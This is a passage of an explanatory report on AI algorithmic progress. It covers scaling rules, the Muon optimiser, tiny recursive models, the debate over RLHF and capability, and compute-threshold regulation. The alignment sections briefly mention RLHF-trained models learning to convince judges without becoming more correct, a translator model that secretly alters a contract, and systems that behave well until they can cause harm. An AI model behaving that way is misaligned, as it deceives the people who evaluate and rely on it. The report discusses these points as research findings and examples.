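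The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any added compute to make the model larger. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and data should grow together, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Under the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, a developer following Kaplan's rule with 10²³ FLOP would train a model of about 220 billion parameters on 75 billion tokens. With the Chinchilla formula, the same compute would train a model of about 15 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens.

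The two rules are almost equally good at 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested. Switching to the Chinchilla rule gives a gain of 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 7 times at 10²³. A researcher with a small compute budget would have had little reason to notice the mistake and gained little from correcting it.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023. At that scale, they attribute a factor of 352 to the move from LSTMs to Transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule, 3.7 to the Chinchilla correction, and 2.6 to all the scale-invariant changes, including mixture of experts. These factors multiply to about 3,360, so the researchers compare their logarithms. By that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

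### The assumptions behind the 88%

The largest Transformer in these experiments took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The extrapolation therefore extends almost five orders of magnitude in compute beyond any model Gundlach and colleagues trained. It assumes that both curves keep the same shape over that range and that the minimum loss is 1.9.

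Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain when extrapolating this far. If the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's were up to 25% larger or smaller, and the curves still matched the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be between 485 and 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout that range, so their majority share is less sensitive to these errors than the total of 3,360.

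The LSTM's exponent is probably the least reliable number. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate at each size and checked that one layer worked better than two, but a better method for training large LSTMs could shrink their gap with Transformers. They also had to assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, which is unclear for many models.

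The total of 3,360 is within a factor of about 6.5 of the earlier estimate of 22,000 that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. This is only weak confirmation, because the earlier estimate may be wrong. They cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting it for selection bias could reduce it by about a factor of ten.

### How fast algorithms improve each year

If gains depend on scale, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who invents nothing new but trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with a larger budget. The developer's efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

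Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made one of the most careful recent estimates of the yearly rate. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model, and assumed that

$$\text{capability} = k \log(\text{training compute}) + b$$

where $k$ measures how much extra compute helps and $b$ measures the quality of everything else. To estimate $k$, they compared models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's Llama, since those shared a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

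That figure is very uncertain. The estimate is a factor of 4 using only the Llama 2 models and 20 using only Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues also assume that the rate is the same at every scale, because they had too little data to test this. Their scores come from finished models, so $b$ includes gains from better data and post-training as well as from better architectures.

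Better data may account for the largest share of these gains. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han tested this by combining model recipes from GPT-2 to the much later OLMo 2 with datasets from the same period. On what they call a naive reading, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from collecting and filtering text better, and work on models mattered much less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that data quality may explain most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress, but warns that relaxing common assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

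Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that all imply costs halve every six to eight months. Two are of the cost of training a model, and the third is of the cost of running one, which can fall for different reasons, such as distilling large models into small ones.

### What it costs to find an improvement

An innovation may need a large compute budget to be beneficial even if it was discovered with a small one. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The inventors of the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight GPUs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the Transformer's benefit at a scale of 1.3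 × 10²² FLOP, more than 300 times as much compute.

Barnett found that developers could have made about half of the 36 innovations with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half would also have been possible with no more than eight Nvidia H100 processors. The two limits exclude different innovations. The experiments behind ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many processors, needed almost no total computation, but they needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

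The estimates leave out failed experiments, most of the later work testing whether an idea still helps in large models, and innovations that commercial laboratories have kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with less compute might have found ways to run the same experiments with less of it. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the amount used for each grew by about 2.5 times a year, so estimates based on past discoveries may understate the compute that future ones will need.

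Counting innovations also gives each one equal weight. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the Transformer accounts for most of the gain and dozens of other changes for very little. Half of the innovations could therefore represent nearly all of the progress or almost none, depending on whether the Transformer is among them. The two studies are compatible, since the Transformer took little compute to develop. Barnett estimates how much compute a discovery requires, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much it helps developers with different compute budgets.

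Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already drawn much the same distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent innovations in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They classed the Transformer, mixture of experts and sparse attention (which relates each token to only some of the earlier ones) as compute-dependent, and rotary position encodings, FlashAttention and layer normalisation as compute-independent. From published results in machine translation, they estimated that the Transformer was equivalent to a 20- to 50-fold increase in compute in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues later put the figure at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

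Sanderson and colleagues also tested some of these methods in two sizes of nanoGPT, a small open language model. The compute-independent methods together gave a gain of up to 3.5 times. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and the larger one about as good as the baseline. This fits the idea that these methods help only at larger scales, but the experiment showed no benefit at either size.

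The result also shows that small experiments can miss methods that help larger models, since a researcher who could train only the smaller model would have rejected those methods. Gundlach and colleagues raise the same problem, that an algorithm may perform worse in every test a researcher can run but better at a scale the researcher can't reach.

The two teams disagree about whether the gain from mixture of experts depends on compute. Sanderson and colleagues say it does, and estimate a roughly sevenfold gain from an experiment with Google's Switch Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a fixed twofold gain, though they accept that newer ways of increasing the number of experts might be scale-dependent. If so, the scale-invariant share of past progress would be even smaller than they estimate.

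### Muon, from speed contests to large training runs

The Muon optimiser is a recent improvement that began outside the frontier laboratories. Keller Jordan and collaborators described it in a 2024 blog post, after using it to set records in open contests to train small models as quickly as possible. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW, the standard choice for years, scales each weight's change separately, using a running average of that weight's past gradients.

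Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. It keeps a running average of the gradients and writes this average as a sum of terms $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, as in the earlier analysis of weight changes. Usually a few terms are much larger than the rest and would dominate the update. Muon sets every $\sigma_i$ to about 1, so the layer also learns from directions that would otherwise have little effect.

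An exact calculation of these terms would be slow, so Muon repeatedly applies a simple polynomial that pushes every $\sigma_i$ towards 1. One common version is

$$\sigma \to 3.4445\,\sigma - 4.7750\,\sigma^3 + 2.0315\,\sigma^5$$

which takes a value of 0.1 to 0.34 and then to 0.99. The polynomial needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very quickly.

Early reports claimed that Muon needed only about half as much compute as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues suspected that the AdamW baselines were poorly tuned. They found that adjusting only the learning rate in a recipe used by several earlier papers could make AdamW training up to twice as fast. They then carefully tuned 11 optimisers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Muon was at most 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and only about 1.1 times as fast on the largest models.

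Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, replied that the decline came from the settings used for the larger models. Searching fully for the best settings at every size would take too much compute, so researchers tune a small model and use a rule to adjust the settings for larger ones. With the rules that Qiu and colleagues consider correct for learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training), Muon kept an advantage of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the rules were wrong.

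These disputes are hard to settle because loss changes so slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in estimated compute, so a small tuning error can create or hide the whole effect. Other results point both ways:

- *Muon* (2025), a study of its use with mixture-of-experts models, reports that it needs 48 to 52% of AdamW's compute and that the saving grows slightly with size.
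- *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a variant of Muon with a different weight-decay rule. Careful tuning of ordinary Muon removed about 90% of the variant's reported gain in small models, but the remainder grew with model size.

The largest direct comparison is Nvidia's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre et al., 2026), which trained mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, using up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW and stayed stable with far more text per update, which makes it easier to spread training over many processors. Benchmark scores were less consistent. For the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon used twice as much text per update as AdamW did.

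| Test | 30B, AdamW | 30B, Muon | 72B, AdamW | 72B, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 54.5 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Coding average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Commonsense average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Khona and colleagues set Muon's learning rate so that its updates were the same average size as AdamW's, instead of tuning it separately. Qiu and colleagues consider this shortcut incorrect, so the comparison could understate how well Muon can perform.

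Several developers have adopted Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, among the models trained with it. It also reports that Kimi K2, which used a variant of Muon, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using Muon for most of the network because it made learning faster and more stable, and keeping AdamW for a few parts such as the embeddings. Muon's advantage evidently persists at large scale, but these reports don't measure its size.

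It is also unclear how much of the advantage survives post-training. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon. In larger models, the reversal came at a lower ratio of data to parameters. They explain the reversal by the gap between the model's score for the correct token and its scores for the wrong ones, relative to the spread of the wrong scores. A large relative gap can survive fine-tuning, and AdamW produced the larger one when there was a lot of pretraining data. If this holds for frontier models, a lower pretraining loss might not produce a better finished model.

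### Small recursive networks

Muon needs a large pretraining run to improve a frontier model, but two designs from 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and its successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), need neither a large run nor a frontier model at any stage. Both are small networks trained directly on puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the 2025 competition, TRM has 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, the grid puzzles that Land's system later attempted.

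TRM makes up for its small size by using the same network many times. It starts with the puzzle $x$, a first guess at the answer $y$, and working notes $z$, all stored as lists of numbers. The network updates the notes several times using $x$, $y$ and the current $z$, then uses the notes to revise the answer. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times, so it can correct mistakes in earlier guesses. A large language model can also revise its work, but normally by writing more text.

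According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), HRM's 5% score on ARC-AGI-2 was the best open-source result when it appeared, and TRM then surpassed it. Training TRM took four H100 processors a little over 48 hours, or about 200 processor-hours, compared with millions for DeepSeek-V3. This still exceeded the compute allowed in the ARC Prize competition.

TRM's accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 is far below that of GPT-5.2, which solved more than half of the tasks without Land's system. TRM also can't do most of what models like GPT-5.2 do. It turns one coloured grid into another, and can't read a question, explain its answer or write a program. It stores a learned set of numbers for each puzzle, so it has to train on a new puzzle's examples before it can attempt the test grid. Researchers have also reported good results on hard Sudokus and mazes, but only after training TRM on those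 kinds of puzzle.

It is not yet clear why the design works as well as it does. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) analyses a single trained copy on one benchmark and compares TRM with only a basic fine-tuned language model. It also acknowledges that it cannot explain why TRM does so much better on ARC-AGI-1 than on ARC-AGI-2. TRM meets the strictest meaning of independence from frontier training, because someone with a few processors can build it and benefit from it. But its results so far come from narrow puzzles, and nobody has shown that recursion in such a small network produces general problem-solving ability.

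## What alignment researchers conclude about safety work and capability

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. RLHF began as part of that research and became a standard step in commercial training, so its effect on capability matters to them. If RLHF makes models more capable, research on it also speeds up AI development and brings any dangers of advanced AI sooner. If it doesn't affect capability, researchers can work on the two separately. If it makes models less capable, competing developers have a reason to skimp on it.

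A safety technique can speed up AI development without raising any test score. If it turns a hard-to-control model into a product people pay for, the revenue can fund larger training runs. Much of the debate among alignment researchers is about this indirect effect.

### Christiano's defence of RLHF research

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He never expected simple RLHF to solve alignment, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI system's actions, and a system might behave well until it could cause harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. But most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 weren't interested in these deeper problems, because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. A working version of RLHF would answer that objection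 and let researchers observe failures instead of guessing at them. It would also supply parts for more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

Christiano holds that RLHF doesn't appear to increase the abilities most directly relevant to risk, and that it speeds up AI only by making systems more useful. He thought this effect was small, because imitation learning worked nearly as well and other developers would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. He "wildly" guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

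He also argues that holding back RLHF could do harm, because people would underestimate AI systems for longer and change would come more abruptly once they realised their mistake. This argument relies partly on the elicitation account, since people can only underestimate abilities that a base model already has.

One commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference. Christiano replied that most scientific work matters because it makes things happen sooner. That is reasonable, but it applies to harms as well as benefits, and he concedes that some of the benefits came late because debate and similar methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected before they started working. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else while others developed RLHF.

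### How much ChatGPT owed to RLHF

The most detailed objection in the comments concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and credited most of its success to RLHF, which they considered the only substantial difference from GPT-3. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot. He thought ChatGPT became popular because anyone could easily talk to it, when few people had noticed how good language models were. He expected that supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

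Two earlier OpenAI models allow a partial test of whether RLHF changes general ability. The company trained text-davinci-002 with supervised learning and text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model, and commenters believed that both started from the same base model. One commenter who used these models most days found text-davinci-003 only slightly better than text-davinci-002. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests and thought ChatGPT was clearly better at dialogue.

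The supervised model had learned from the answers that human reviewers rated highest, so both models learned from human preferences. Comparing them therefore can't show what a model without any such training would have been like.

The critic's second test case was Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot for its Bing search engine, which the critic called "economically unviable". Another commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF. A third participant in the discussion of Christiano's post thought that Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. RLHF may improve typical answers only modestly but prevent many more of the worst ones, which could explain both sides' observations. A company worried about its reputation would pay a lot to prevent those answers, but doing so would barely raise the model's score on a benchmark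 of average accuracy.

Christiano and the critic ended up closer than they began. The critic was counting $200 to $500 billion of AI investment a year, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%, which Christiano said he would probably accept. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed 8 to 16. Both guesses are for ChatGPT as a whole, and neither comes from a detailed model. They disagree about the size of an economic effect, and neither estimate assumes that RLHF made the model better at reasoning.

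Another commenter worried that RLHF distorts what a model has learned about the world. A base model learns how conversations actually go, the commenter argued, and tuning it for politeness teaches it that people are nicer than they are, which could change its other predictions in unexpected ways. Christiano answered that almost all the distortions people cited came from supervised fine-tuning, and asked for direct evidence of danger. Shapira and colleagues later found that base models predict human bargaining better than aligned ones, which supports the claim of distortion. But their aligned models had typically been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so the difference may not come from RLHF, and predicting bargaining less well doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

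### The case for a negative alignment tax

While Christiano treats any gain in capability from RLHF as a small side effect, *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) treats such gains as a goal. It argues that competition pushes developers towards more capable systems whatever safety researchers do. Safety methods that reduce capability are therefore at a disadvantage, but methods that increase it will attract even developers who don't care about safety. The post's main example is RLHF, which made models less toxic and more useful, and which all the leading laboratories adopted. It grants that RLHF is imperfect and probably won't work for much more advanced systems.

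*Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) similarly argues that capability has many aspects, and that limiting some of them can make a model worth paying for, as happened with instruction tuning and RLHF.

As evidence, the 2024 post points out that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model. That is true for someone who wants a question answered, but the two models had nearly the same average score on the exams OpenAI gave them. The alignment tax was therefore negative for usefulness and about zero for exam performance.

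RLHF as a whole can have a negative tax even if the part that matters for safety has a positive one. Developers usually reward a mixture of helpful and harmless behaviour. Suppose training on both raises a model's usefulness score from 50 to 80, while training on helpfulness alone would raise it to 85. RLHF still has a negative tax overall, but the harmlessness training lowers the score by five points, and a developer who cared only about usefulness would drop it. The argument from competition works only if the safety-relevant part does not itself reduce usefulness.

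### What the survey asked

The post begins with a 2024 survey by the company AE Studio. About 65% of the alignment researchers who responded disagreed that "advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals". About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports about 125 respondents. Nearly all of them came through posts on two internet forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, according to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. AE Studio offered to give $40 to charity for each respondent who was a researcher with current grant funding. The post on negative taxes describes the sample as over one hundred grant-funded researchers, but the list of donations covers 93.

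One reader gave up on the survey because it was long and many of its questions didn't interest them, and suspected that those who finished it were mostly junior. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding, that about 75% had done this work for more than a year, and that they included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Most respondents therefore worked in the field, but they may not have been typical of it. In a random sample of 125, a result of 65% would have a margin of error of about eight points, but the additional error from who chose to respond is unknown.

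The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. People can believe that a laboratory should pursue both goals whether they think RLHF makes models slightly worse at mathematics, has no effect, or helps. All of them would disagree that the goals are mutually exclusive, so the 65% is consistent with a positive, zero or negative tax. The other statement is about what researchers should do, and the answer depends on how they weigh benefits against risks. Two respondents told AE Studio that the questions were unclear.

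The result is also hard to read as enthusiasm for capability research, because more than 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. AE Studio suggests that respondents think capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment research adds little to the pace. That would explain both answers, but it is closer to Christiano's view than to the case for a negative tax. AE Studio also has a stake in the question, since it argues on its website that the alignment that survives further training will be the kind that makes models more capable.

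The respondents also wrongly predicted that the community would see the two goals as incompatible, which is useful to know when planning research or policy with them. Learning what RLHF does to a model's reasoning would still require experiments on models before and after training, even with a better survey.

### When the two overlap by definition

Some researchers doubt that the distinction between alignment and capability is clear enough to support these arguments. If an aligned system is one that does what its user wants, then alignment requires capability. A model that tries to translate a contract but doesn't know the language has failed its user, and teaching it the language would improve both alignment and capability.

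*Capabilities ∩ alignment research* argues that alignment and capabilities work need not be unrelated or in conflict, and gives RLHF as the most prominent example of work that advances both. It also lists research on factual accuracy, reasoning, and supervising models that outperform people at a task. A reader's comment on *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, a 2025 follow-up to the case for a negative alignment tax, adds that techniques invented for one purpose can be used for the other. For example, methods that keep an agent's reasoning on task could also serve alignment.

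Alignment and capability work do overlap, but how large the overlap looks depends on how alignment is defined. If alignment means giving users what they want, nearly every improvement counts as alignment, and the alignment tax is negative almost by definition. A narrower definition covers only what the system is trying to do. Under that definition, a system that tries to translate a contract faithfully but fails is still aligned, while a skilled translator that secretly changes the contract is misaligned. FlashAttention, which makes a model cheaper to run without changing its answers, then counts only as capability work.

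The narrower definition also fits the experiments better. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with RLHF, the models became better at convincing judges but not at finding correct answers. A single measure of "doing what people want" would have shown this as progress.

### Compute thresholds and tests at release

Regulators care more about whether their rules will cover a gain than about whether it counts as alignment or capability. Some proposals would regulate AI through the compute used in training. Davidson and colleagues explain that this is attractive because few organisations could afford to train a model like GPT-4, whose compute cost an estimated $30 to $90 million, and a government could find them by tracking large quantities of AI chips. But this tracking would not reveal someone improving a finished model with cheap fine-tuning, a better prompt or new tools.

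Suppose a rule applies above a certain amount of training compute, and a developer trains a model with 30% of that amount. If the developer then adds a tool with a compute-equivalent gain of 5, the model performs on tasks the tool helps with like one trained with 1.5 times the threshold, but the rule still doesn't apply. The model won't be equally good at other tasks, but the capability it gains could still be dangerous. Davidson and colleagues mention a research agent that linked a language model to robotic hardware for synthesising chemicals. They conclude that governments should keep rules on training but extend them to later enhancements and to deployment.

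Developers test models before release to see whether they could, for example, help someone acquire weapons. These tests give only a lower bound on a model's capability, because users may later find cheap enhancements that make the same model more capable. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best enhancements available and adding a safety buffer, so that protective measures begin below the level of capability considered dangerous. They cite a 2023 Anthropic policy that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a capability threshold as met if it passed half the tasks.

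Even a 10% pass mark can greatly underestimate what a model can do. Gemma solved Yang and colleagues' sensor-data task 5% of the time with the original harness, which would have counted as a failure, but nearly always with a better one. The task was harmless, and the example supports testing with good tools more than it supports a larger buffer.

Developers may need a smaller buffer if they keep control of the model. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor how customers use it and restrict access when someone finds a risky enhancement. Developers can't do this once they have published the weights.

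Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the largest gains still need large compute. Gundlach and colleagues' historical estimates support this, since most of the progress came from changes whose benefit grew with scale. Enhancements also often help larger models more. Davidson and colleagues note that this was true of chain-of-thought prompting, and that small versions of Toolformer had trouble learning to use tools. Training a model on a stronger model's explanations can't improve the strongest model. So the most capable systems will probably still depend on expensive training runs, and a compute threshold remains a sensible way to decide which models need the closest attention.

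But if larger models gain more from later enhancements, tests at release will understate future capability most for those models, which are the ones that matter most. The size of the buffer they need depends on how far developers can combine enhancements. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish as developers add more enhancements, but had too little data to say whether the total gain has a ceiling.
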